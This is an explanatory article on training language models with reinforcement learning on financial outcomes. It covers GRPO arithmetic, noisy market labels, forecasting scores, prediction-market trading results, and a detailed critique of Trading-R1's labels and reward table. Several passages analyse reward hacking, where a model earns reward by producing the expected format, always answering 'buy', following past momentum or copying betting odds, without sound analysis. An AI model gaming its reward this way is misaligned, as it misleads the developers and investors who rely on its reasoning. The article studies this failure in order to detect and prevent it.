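# Reinforcement learning on market outcomes: does it teach language models sound financial reasoning or only the answer format?

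## What is being trained, and what "sound reasoning" means here

Reinforcement learning on market outcomes trains a language model to make investment decisions. The model receives information about a company or a market, writes an analysis, and finishes with a decision such as buy, hold or sell. A program then scores the decision against what prices did afterwards. This score is the reward, and training makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely. Developers took the method from mathematics and programming, where it is now a standard way to improve models on multi-step problems. The worry in finance is that a model could earn the reward by writing something that looks like an analyst's report and then guessing, because the reward depends on the decision and the market but not on the analysis.

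### From prompt to reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because the draw is random, the same prompt (the input text) can produce different rollouts, or complete outputs, on different tries.

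Developers separate thinking from answering by convention, since nothing in this procedure does so. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The text before the final answer is called the reasoning trace. A trace can help because each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down, but it may not. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that such text is an interface and does not guarantee reasoning.

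One financial example is the model in *Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It reads prices, accounts, news and sentiment about one stock, writes an investment thesis of six to eight thousand tokens, and then picks one of five ratings from strong sell to strong buy. The rating takes up only a few tokens.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer, and the result is the reward. The program extracts the answer and compares it with a reference or, if the answer is computer code, runs the code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such programs, traces the name RLVR to Tülu 3, a published training recipe. The older alternative is to train a second model on people's preferences between outputs and use its scores as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes checkable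 rewards as often less noisy than learned ones, though they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek-AI chose one and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. That choice is sensible where a right answer is hard to reach by bad reasoning. It looks much less sensible in finance, where the reference answer is usually a market label, a "correct" decision computed from later prices.

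### One GRPO update, step by step

If a model nearly always answers a question correctly, a reward of 1 for another correct answer provides almost no new information. Training therefore needs a baseline to compare each reward with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, computes this baseline from the rewards of other rollouts for the same prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization, the method GRPO simplified, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward.

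Suppose the model is asked how many times a company's operating profit of 120 million covers its interest payments of 30 million. The correct answer is 4. The software samples eight rollouts. Five end with the answer 4 and get a reward of 1, and the other three get 0.

1. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625.
2. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean, is the square root of (5 × 0.375² + 3 × 0.625²)/8, or about 0.484.
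3. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

A right rollout gets an advantage of 0.375/0.484, about +0.77, and a wrong one gets −0.625/0.484, about −1.29. The wrong rollouts' advantages are farther from zero because wrong rollouts are rarer, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

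4. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes each token of the five right rollouts more probable in its context, and each token of the three wrong ones less probable.

Two brakes keep the step small. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The token then contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

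to the quantity that training maximises, so there is nothing further to gain from raising a good token's probability once $\rho$ passes $1+\varepsilon$, or from lowering a bad token's once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* also averages over the length of each rollout, which spreads the same advantage more thinly over a long trace.

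The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it with division by the group size, as above; code that divides by the group size minus one would give +0.72 and −1.21. Hugging Face's widely used training library, TRL, lets users skip the division by the standard deviation because, according to the *TRL documentation*, it may bias training by question difficulty. For example, if seven of eight rollouts were right, the single wrong one would get −2.65.

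When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. More important for finance, GRPO has no explicit way to credit individual steps, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. A rollout that reached 4 through two errors that cancelled out gets an advantage of +0.77 on both errors. A rollout that set up the division correctly and then miscopied the result gets −1.29 on every step, including the correct ones. GRPO relies on good steps appearing more often, over many prompts, in rollouts that earn high rewards, so that they gain on balance. How well this works depends on how strong that association is.

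### Why mathematics suits the method and markets do not

In the next example, the model must decide whether to buy or sell the same company's shares for the next two weeks. It answers "buy" in five rollouts and "sell" in three. The shares beat the index, so the label is "buy", and each "buy" rollout again gets +0.77 while each "sell" rollout gets −1.29. One of the "buy" rollouts misread the interest bill as profit, but it still gets +0.77. The shares may also have risen only because of an unforeseeable takeover rumour. If bad news had arrived instead, the same eight texts would have received +1.29 for each "sell" and −0.77 for each "buy".

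*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes forecasting from mathematics and code by the randomness in the answer itself. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, note that in training, a lucky guess may therefore be correct and a well-supported forecast wrong. They add that outcomes can take weeks or months to arrive. Among researchers who train models on markets, Xiao and colleagues likewise write that reasonable choices can lead to divergent outcomes, and Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1* (a different system from Trading-R1), call market returns verifiable but noisy.

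Sampling more rollouts does not reduce this luck, because all rollouts for one prompt are scored against the same two weeks of prices. Only more dates and more stocks can average it out, and stocks tend to move together, so a thousand stocks on one date provide far fewer than a thousand independent examples.

A model can also be right by accident more easily when it chooses between buy and sell, because a random choice is right about half the time and a botched calculation rarely gives the correct number.

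Gupta and Joshi's account of checker errors gives a rough sense of scale. Let $r^*$ be 1 if a response deserves a reward and 0 if not. The designer has to decide what "deserves" means, and if the aim is valid reasoning, then a correct answer reached by flawed steps counts as a false positive. Write $\rho^+$ for the rate at which the checker rewards undeserving responses and $\rho^-$ for the rate at which it rejects deserving ones. If errors depend on nothing else, the average reward is

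$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the first term, which leaves a learning signal proportional to $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. As an invented example, suppose that in arithmetic, unsound work reaches the right answer 5% of the time and sound work misses it 5% of the time. The factor is then 0.90. Now suppose that in the stock market, sound analysis predicts the direction correctly 55% of the time and unsound analysis 50%. The factor is then 0.05, one-eighteenth as large. A model could in principle still learn from this signal, but it is weak.

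This kind of luck at least favors no particular response, since the model cannot cause it. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which follow some feature of the response that a model can learn to produce. Markets can cause systematic errors too. If prices rose through most of the training period, "buy" was rewarded more often than not, whatever reasoning the trace contained. A model that learns to say "buy" in that period is close to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

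Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, in general, a developer cannot detect this from the training logs alone. If two different accounts of which accepted responses were truly correct both fit the checker's verdicts, training would have run identically under either, so the logs cannot show which is right. The proof assumes a checker that never rejects a correct response. Market labels often reject sound analyses, but dropping the assumption only adds to the accounts that fit the logs, so evidence about the reasoning still has to come from outside the reward.

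### Four properties, and what it means to learn only the format

Even an investor who cares only about returns has reason to care how a model reasons, because a few months of returns usually cannot show whether the model will keep making money. The written analysis is then a large part of the reason to trust the model or not. "Sound reasoning" covers at least four properties, and a model can have some of them without the others, so the phrase is too loose to test as a single thing.

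The claims in the trace should match the input. If the accounts show interest of 30 million and the trace gives it as 13 million, or cites a news story that was not in the prompt, the analysis has failed before it reaches any judgement. Checking this requires only the trace and the input, not prices.

The decision should follow from the claims. A trace that lists falling sales and mounting debt but ends in "strong buy" fails, even if every figure is accurate. Sun and colleagues use a second model to judge both whether the claims are accurate and whether the decision follows from them. The second property is harder to score because the same facts can often support either a buy or a hold, so a judge can detect a contradiction more reliably than it can confirm good judgement.

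The answer should depend on the written trace. A model could settle on "buy" from the company's name alone and then write an accurate, well-argued essay in favour of buying. Reading the essay would not reveal this, so the tester has to intervene, for instance by cutting the trace short and checking whether the answer changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, treat a trace as causally important only if the question does not already fix the answer. They note that a trace can be easy to check but have no effect on the answer, or drive the answer but be too vague to check.

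Finally, the skill should hold on new dates and in other markets. A rule that worked only because technology shares were rising will fail when they stop rising. The dates must also be new to the model, because its training text may include reports of the price moves it is later asked to predict. Using information that was not available on the decision date, including remembered prices, is called look-ahead bias.

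Such tests very often use two measures of performance. Excess return is an investment's return minus that of a benchmark index over the same period. If a stock gains 3% while the index gains 2%, its excess return is one percentage point. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) divided by the variability of returns, so a strategy that averages 8% a year above that rate with a standard deviation of 16% has a ratio of 0.5. Both measure financial results, and over a short period luck can produce a good figure on either.

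A model has learned only the format if its outputs have the expected structure, such as tags, headed sections, bullet points, citation marks and a valid rating, but lack these four properties. This is a matter of degree. If a model's claims are accurate and its decisions follow from them, but its answers do not depend on the trace, it has learned to write a decent research note. An analyst may find the note useful, but it does not show why the model chose "buy".

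Developers seldom rely on the outcome reward alone. Many begin with a supervised warm start, training the model on example analyses so that it already writes something like the desired text when reinforcement learning begins. A reasoning check is a reward or filter that scores the written analysis itself, usually with a rule or a second model. It targets the quality of the analysis directly, but the model can learn to exploit this check too. A format reward scores the structure of the text. DeepSeek-AI gave its format reward, for using the tags, the same weight as its reward for correct answers.

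In mathematics, pairing a format reward with a correct-answer reward is fairly harmless because both are reliable. When a market label replaces the correct answer, the format is likely to be learned first and best, since only the format reward scores the same text the same way every time. Once all eight rollouts are correctly formatted, the format reward is equal across the group and no longer affects the advantages. The advantages then depend only on the market reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them to the same +0.77 and −1.29 whether that reward reflects analysis or a takeover rumour.

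## Choosing what the answer is checked against: calculations, events or prices

A developer can reduce the role of luck in the reward by checking the model's answer against something other than a share price. Many financial questions have answers that can be calculated, such as a ratio or a tax bill. Many others are about whether an event will happen, such as a central bank cutting interest rates by June. Calculations, events and price moves differ in how noisy the answer is, how long the developer must wait for it, and how much a right answer from the model reveals about its reasoning.

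### Calculated answers

*Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, first on example analyses and then with GRPO. Each GRPO training item contains only a question and a reference answer. A rollout earns one point for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags, with nothing outside them. It earns a second point if another model, Qwen2.5-Max, judges that the answer means the same as the reference. The judge assesses only the text inside the answer tags, so the content of the reasoning is not scored.

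A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when it is easy to guess. One of Fin-R1's training questions asks whether a tweet about American consumers' fears over jobs and debt is bearish, bullish or neutral, and a random guess would be right one time in three.

In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) took much of their material from professional exams with multiple-choice questions, which they had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite as open questions to make guessing harder. The formula for checker errors in the previous section shows why this should help. Suppose again that sound work misses the right answer 5% of the time. If unsound work picks one of four options at random, the learning signal falls to 1 − 0.25 − 0.05, or 0.70 of its full strength. If the question is open and unsound work reaches the right answer only 5% of the time, the signal is 0.90.

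FEVO's reward is −2.0 for a badly formatted response, −1.5 for a well-formatted wrong answer and +2.0 for a well-formatted right one. Getting the format right therefore adds 0.5, and getting the answer right as well adds another 3.5. In Fin-R1, correct format and a correct answer add one point each.

Pang and colleagues justify scoring only the answer by writing that "a correct final response validates the entire reasoning trajectory". How they prepared their data gives some reason to doubt this. Before reinforcement learning, they collected example traces for the model to imitate and had GPT-4o remove those that reached the right answer by a fluke, without a logical path to it.

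A more cautious approach is to train only on questions whose answers can be checked reliably. Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, point out that many financial questions are open-ended or refer to documents the model cannot see, and that a rule-based reward on such questions can reward formatting. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a short program could check the answer to a question. The classifier does not judge whether a particular answer is correct. On held-out questions, 98% of those it selected were checkable, and it found 92% of the checkable ones. The team then ran GRPO on selected questions, without first training the model on example analyses.

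| Starting model | Developers | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Pang and colleagues | 74.25 | 77.83 |
| FEVO model after example traces | Pang and colleagues | 76.65 | 85.01 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Hayrapetyan and colleagues | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hayrapetyan and colleagues | 61.0 | 64.0 |

The two teams used different tests, so only the changes in their scores can be compared, and only roughly. On Hayrapetyan and colleagues' 778 questions, a three-point gain is about 23 more correct answers. A single score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so neither model's gain would be convincing alone, but the evidence is somewhat stronger because both models improved by the same amount. In a separate run, Hayrapetyan and colleagues further trained a model that had already learned from examples, using questions it had failed at least three times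 out of four, and its score rose by 0.4 points, or three questions.

FEVO's average gains were uneven across tests. When Pang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its score on an accountancy exam rose by almost 12 points. Its score on a set of only financial computation and reasoning questions rose by just 1.5 points, and its score on a general mathematics test fell from 81.0 to 74.8. When the model was first trained on extra financial text and example traces, reinforcement learning then added 10 points on the computation set and also improved its mathematics score. The reward alone seems to have helped mostly with exam knowledge, and to have improved calculation much more when the model had already learned a way to work through problems. One of the financial benchmarks, CFLUE, is also among FEVO's training sources, so that score may partly reflect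 familiarity.

Scores also depend heavily on the choice of test. Liu and colleagues report an average of 75.2 for Fin-R1, more than 17 points above the next-best model of its size. Pang and colleagues ran the same model on their own seven benchmarks and got 62.16.

None of these scores measures how often a correct answer follows from a wrong step. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it asks for intermediate quantities as well as decisions, and a response passes only if every required part is right. It has 205 invented problems in financial risk management, 30 of which combine several mechanisms in sequence. In a simple case, a bank holds $50 million of liquid assets against $45 million of expected outflows, a coverage ratio of 111%. A downgrade then disqualifies $8 million of the assets, and the ratio drops to 93%. A model that divides correctly but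 doesn't update the assets will still get 111% and wrongly classify the bank as covered.

The strongest of eleven model configurations, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 90.2% of the tasks. Two of the failures by other models show how a calculation and a decision can come apart:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview correctly calculated that a borrower's probability of default under stress was 23.62%. It then compared the wrong figure, the unstressed 13.39%, with the 15% threshold for closer monitoring, and reported no breach.
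- GPT-6 Luna correctly decided to escalate a case, but it had converted the collateral wrongly and understated the exposure at default, which is the amount outstanding if the borrower fails to pay.

A reward based only on the decision would give full reward to GPT-6 Luna's response and none to Gemini's. Yousefi and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate kinds of error and warn that they do not show how common each kind is, so there is no measured rate from finance to put into the checker-error formula.

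Asking for more intermediate quantities makes a lucky pass less likely, but sound work can also fail in more ways. On RiskReason's shorter tasks, the eleven configurations together passed 65% of the attempts with one to three outputs and 47% of those with ten or more. Some failures came from missing fields or unusual signs. The reference answers also have problems. For example, one task contains two conflicting definitions of leverage. Calculated answers are therefore still noisy, though much less so than prices. Scoring the steps themselves requires another kind of check, such as Fin-PRM, a model that rates steps in financial reasoning.

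RiskReason results also give a first hint of how far financial training carries over to new problems. DianJin-R1-7B, whose developers trained it on example traces and then with GRPO on financial questions, passed 14 of the 205 tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, passed 13. Fin-o1-8B, another finance model trained with examples and GRPO, passed 59, so models trained this way do not all score as low as DianJin-R1-7B. Yousefi and colleagues did not fully standardise the test conditions, and neither comparison isolates the effect of training.

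### Resolved events

Prediction markets are a convenient source of questions about events. On exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. The exchange later records the outcome, and a program can score the model's forecast against it.

The usual score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a model gives a rate cut a 70% chance, its score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the cut happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

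If the event's true probability is $\pi$, the expected score is

$$(p-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$$

The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, so a model scores best on average by reporting that probability. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. It is 0.21 for an event with a true probability of 70%.

A model is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of forecasts. If 40% of all questions resolve "yes", a model that answers 40% every time has a calibration error of zero, even though its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

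Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the negative Brier score as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before the forecast date, and later added automatically generated questions (they report both 100,000 and 90,000). The model saw each question once, in date order, because repeated passes led it to memorise the outcomes. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

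| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Same 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Some of that improvement may come from combining seven runs, although a single ReMax model trained on only the 10,000 real questions reached 0.199. This is decent evidence that training on noisy outcomes can improve a model's forecasts.

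But it depended on a change to the algorithm. ReMax and the modified GRPO both skip dividing by the standard deviation. With standard GRPO and no extra safeguards, 39% of the forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. With the modified version, the share was 8%.

For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 90%, and half the rollouts say 0.9 while the other half say 1.0. The rollouts that say 1.0 score 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so on average they score lower, as they should. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring half an advantage of +1 and the other half −1, however large the gap. The 1.0 rollouts then gain nine times out of ten and lose the same amount one time in ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty. Standard GRPO has this problem whenever outcomes are uncertain, even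 with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

Without the division, some outputs switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, which made the outputs more readable. Their scorer could also add a bonus for the explanation's quality. However, they tested only the probabilities, so their results show better accuracy and calibration but not whether the explanations were sound or influenced the forecasts.

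One way to remove luck from the training target is to replace the outcome with a probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* uses a die to show the effect of luck. The best forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but the correct forecast never earns the maximum reward because the outcome of any single roll is 0 or 1. The thesis tests how much this randomness matters using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model was trained on the exact answers. A second copy was trained on random targets, so an answer of 60 became 100 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. A third copy was rewarded only for the format.

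After 512 examples, the copy trained on exact answers got about 75% of the problems right and the format-only copy about 67.5%. The copy trained on coin flips averaged about 65% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so it learned nothing from the noisy outcomes beyond the format, and they may have done some harm. Market labels raise the same worry, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks. In a note added in October 2026, the thesis's author regrets having kept the division by the standard deviation during training and says that this weakens the outcome-based results. The run was also short, and Turtel and colleagues' success with more data and no division suggests that models do learn from outcomes, but slowly.

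For real events, the thesis used current Polymarket prices as the target, on the 512 markets with the most trading. The reward was negative cross-entropy, another score that favours honest probabilities, where closer to zero is better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored −0.62. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters finished with about the same score as the smaller one, which the thesis attributes to the short news summaries they all received. An earlier attempt to train on outcomes had produced models that answered 50% to every question.

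A market price is a less noisy target than an event's outcome and is available immediately, but it rewards the model most for matching the market. A model that correctly disagreed with the market would lose reward for it. Training on prices is a reasonable way to teach calibration, but a poor way to train an investor's model, which is useful only where its forecasts contain information that the price does not reflect.

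Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, kept real outcomes and waited for them. Each evening their system gives a model up to 500 new questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model has to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores the rollouts, looks up the answers the following evening, then calculates the negative Brier scores and updates the model. Because nobody knows the answers at forecast time, the model cannot have memorised them. The system discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not retrieve their answers on schedule. Next-day questions also exclude anything that takes months to resolve, which includes much of what matters to a company's value.

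After eight days of training this way, three small models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration on a common set of 500 questions. They also improved on question types they had not trained on. But the web searches could reach prediction markets and betting odds, and a model that learned to find and repeat the odds would improve on all three measures without analysing anything. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such sites give an advantage but leave studying its effect to later work. Both the reward and the tests score only the final answer, so they cannot show whether the models got better at analysis or at copying odds.

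### Price moves on the same scale

Expected Brier scores allow a rough comparison between price moves and other events. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that good analysis gives a 55% chance of correctly predicting a share's direction over two weeks. A forecaster who knows this and says 55% has an expected score of 0.2475, against 0.25 for one who always says 50%, so the skill improves the expected score by only 0.0025. For an event with a true probability of 90%, knowing the probability improves it by 0.16, or 64 times as much.

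The difference in the amount of data needed is even larger. The skilled forecaster's average lead reaches twice its standard error after about nine independent events of the 90% kind, compared with about 1,600 independent price moves for the share.

Checking answers against share prices can also penalize correct analysis of a company. A model may correctly work out that profits will rise and predict that the shares will rise too, but the shares may fall because investors had expected a larger increase in profits. The model would have been rewarded if the question had been about profits.

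| Target | Noise | Delay | What a right answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated answer | Low, mostly from ambiguous questions and faulty references | None | A fair amount if the question is open, less if the model can guess |
| Resolved event | Moderate to high, depending on the question | Days to years | Little for one event; over many events, forecasting skill but not its source |
| Price move | Very high | Set by the chosen holding period | Very little for one trade |

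Prices are plentiful, always resolve, and are closer than calculations or events to what an investor cares about. A developer could reasonably use calculations to teach accurate work and events to teach calibration before using prices as labels.

### Why good forecasts can still lose money

An accurate forecast can still lead to a losing trade, because profit depends on the gap between the true probability and the price. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60% and its contract costs 60 cents, plus one cent in fees. If a model estimates 65%, its expected Brier score is only 0.0025 worse than if it had estimated 60%. But a model trading on that estimate will buy the contract and lose an average of one cent each time.

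A model can also make a profit while forecasting less accurately than the market overall. Turtel and colleagues' model did so in a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every test question, making $52 on $433 of stakes. They report a return of about 10%, but these figures give 12%. Almost all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The untrained model also made a profit in simulation, so training does not explain all of the trained model's profit. The simulation assumed that every bet would go through at the quoted price plus one cent.

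In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied several trading rules to the same stored Polymarket forecasts to isolate the effect of the rule. Staking $10 on every forecast that looked favourable lost 10.7%. Staking in proportion to the model's disagreement with the market lost 55.5%, because it bets the most where the model is most likely to be badly wrong. The team's own system discarded forecasts with problems such as stale data or low confidence, leaving 42 trades. These lost 4.7% with $10 stakes, but made 15.9% with stakes set by a cautious version of the Kelly formula, which bases the size of a bet on the estimated advantage and the odds.

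These forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The experiment therefore shows that the same forecasts can produce a large loss or a profit depending on the rule, but not that good forecasts lose money. The profit is also uncertain, since the return on a larger set of 132 trades with equal stakes was 5.9%, with a 95% interval from −4.5% to 16.1%.

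Wang and colleagues also point to losses in live trading. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Trading costs probably contributed, since the gap between buying and selling prices on prediction markets is often two to five cents, and a model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 has already lost 4%. Weak forecasts also contributed. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model's first trade in each market was among the best predictors of its final result, while the amount of research it did made no clear difference. The same six models lost an average of only 1.1% over one month on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets, and one made no trades.

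The most direct warning for RLVR comes from an experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues. Training a model on whether it predicted the market correctly raised its accuracy but worsened its trading return, and the most accurate agent lost 14.8%. Accuracy can rise while returns fall because accuracy ignores the size of each gain or loss. A model that stakes the same amount on each of ten trades, gains 0.5% on nine and loses 6% on the other is 90% accurate but loses 1.5% of one stake overall.

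## Turning prices into a label, and what the label can teach

To check answers against prices, a developer needs a rule that turns a price history into a "correct" decision. The rule determines how far ahead to look, how large a price move has to be to count, and how often each decision will be correct. Trading-R1 is a good case to study because it gives its rule as an algorithm, so readers can redo the calculation.

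### Trading-R1's labels

The algorithm first smooths each stock's daily prices with an exponential moving average, a running average that gives recent days more weight. With the published setting, the latest price gets half of the weight, the previous day's a quarter, the one before an eighth, and so on. For each date, the algorithm then:

1. calculates the percentage change in the smoothed price over 3, 7 and 15 days;
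2. divides each change by its volatility, the standard deviation of the same kind of change over 20 days, so that a 4% move counts for more in a calm stock than in a jumpy one;
3. adds the three results with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2;
4. ranks the total against the same stock's totals on all other dates. The top 15% of dates become "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", the next 38% "hold", the next 12% "sell" and the bottom 3% "strong sell".

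Suppose a stock's smoothed price is $156 on the date in question. This figure and those below are invented, but the arithmetic follows the published pseudocode.

| Period | Earlier smoothed price | Change | Volatility | Change ÷ volatility | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $153 | +1.96% | 2.0% | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 7 days | $150 | +4.00% | 3.2% | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
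| 15 days | $160 | −2.50% | 5.0% | −0.50 | 0.2 | −0.10 |

The total is 0.82. If this stock's cut-offs for "buy" and "strong buy" are 0.35 and 1.40, the label is "buy".

Because the cut-offs are percentiles, the label doesn't show whether a buyer would have made money. A stock that fell for most of the period still has 47% of its dates labelled "buy" or "strong buy", and on some of those dates it may have fallen less than usual. Every stock also gets the same mix of labels, so a model cannot learn from them that one company was a better investment than another. Xiao and colleagues chose a mix that leans towards buying because their 14 tickers are large American companies and index funds, which have tended to rise over the long run.

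### Past returns or future returns?

The label should record what happened next, but the worked example compares the current price with earlier ones. Xiao and colleagues write in two places that they use forward returns, which need a negative shift, but their pseudocode subtracts `EMA.shift(τ)` from `EMA`. In pandas, the Python library whose notation it follows, a positive shift brings an earlier value to the current row, so the result is the change over the past 3, 7 or 15 days.

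No later step in the pseudocode corrects this, and a single correction at the end could not fix it. Moving every label back seven days would turn the 7-day change into a forward return, but eight days of the 15-day change would still be in the past.

The pseudocode plausibly contains a mistake, since the whole design is meant to predict outcomes. In May 2026, Tauric Research, the group behind the model, described its public Trading-R1 repository only as "Terminal coming soon ...", so it had probably not released the labelling code by then. It is unclear which version Tauric used to train the model.

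The difference matters because, if the labels use past returns, a model can come close to calculating the answer from the prompt. Trading-R1's prompts can include 15 days of prices along with moving averages and momentum indicators. In the example, a model that answered "buy" after the 4% rise over seven days would match the label whatever the stock did next. Xiao and colleagues randomly drop kinds of input, so some prompts leave out the price data, but news stories often mention recent price moves too.

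Such a model would learn trailing momentum, which means buying whatever has just gone up. It could analyze the data accurately, give a rating that follows from the analysis, and earn excellent training scores without any skill at forecasting. Momentum sometimes makes money, but not reliably. *FinRankGRPO* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a portfolio built by ranking 15 funds on their previous two weeks' returns had a Sharpe ratio of 0.24, compared with 0.50 for holding equal amounts of all 15.

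Forward returns would be much better, but the smoothing would still carry some past price movement into the label. Suppose a price has been steady at $100 and jumps to $104 today. The smoothed price is now $102. If the actual price then stays at $104 for three days, the smoothed price climbs to $103.75, and the algorithm records a forward gain of 1.7% even though the actual price did not change over those days.

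This leak would inflate scores even if prices followed a random walk with steady volatility, so that nobody could predict them. A model that predicts "up" whenever the latest price is above the smoothed one would still match the direction of the 3-day forward change about 62% of the time, and that of the weighted total about 59% of the time. A score of 59% on this label would be no evidence of forecasting skill. Measuring returns from actual closing prices would fix the problem, and a developer can test for it by checking how well past prices alone predict the labels.

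### What the decision reward favours

A table of scores turns the label into a reward. In the published version, the rows are the model's ratings and the columns are the labels. The last column below is the average score a model would get by giving that row's rating every time, calculated from the share of each label.

| Model's rating | Strong sell (3%) | Sell (12%) | Hold (38%) | Buy (32%) | Strong buy (15%) | Average if always given |
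|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sell | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −2.00 | −2.25 | −1.33 |
| Sell | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −0.92 |
| Hold | −1.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −0.33 |
| Buy | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Strong buy | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

For example, always answering "buy" earns an average reward of about −0.06 (0.03 × (−1.75) + 0.12 × (−1.25) + 0.38 × (−0.75) + 0.32 × 1.00 + 0.15 × 0.75). This is the best choice for a model with no information about the stock.

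Xiao and colleagues write that the scores penalize wrongly bullish calls about 12% more than wrongly bearish ones, because markets fall faster than they rise. But the printed table penalizes wrongly bearish calls more, with a penalty of 2.25 for a "strong sell" on a stock labelled "strong buy" and 2.00 for the reverse mistake. Swapping the table's rows and columns would resolve this mismatch but contradict their description of the penalties for "hold".

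A response with no valid rating scores −1.5. Learning to end every response with a valid "buy" therefore raises the average from −1.5 to −0.06, which is 58% of the distance to a perfect score of 1.00. Trading-R1 trains on the format before this stage, so most of that gain comes earlier. A developer who sees the decision reward rise should still check how much of the rise came from more responses having a valid rating.

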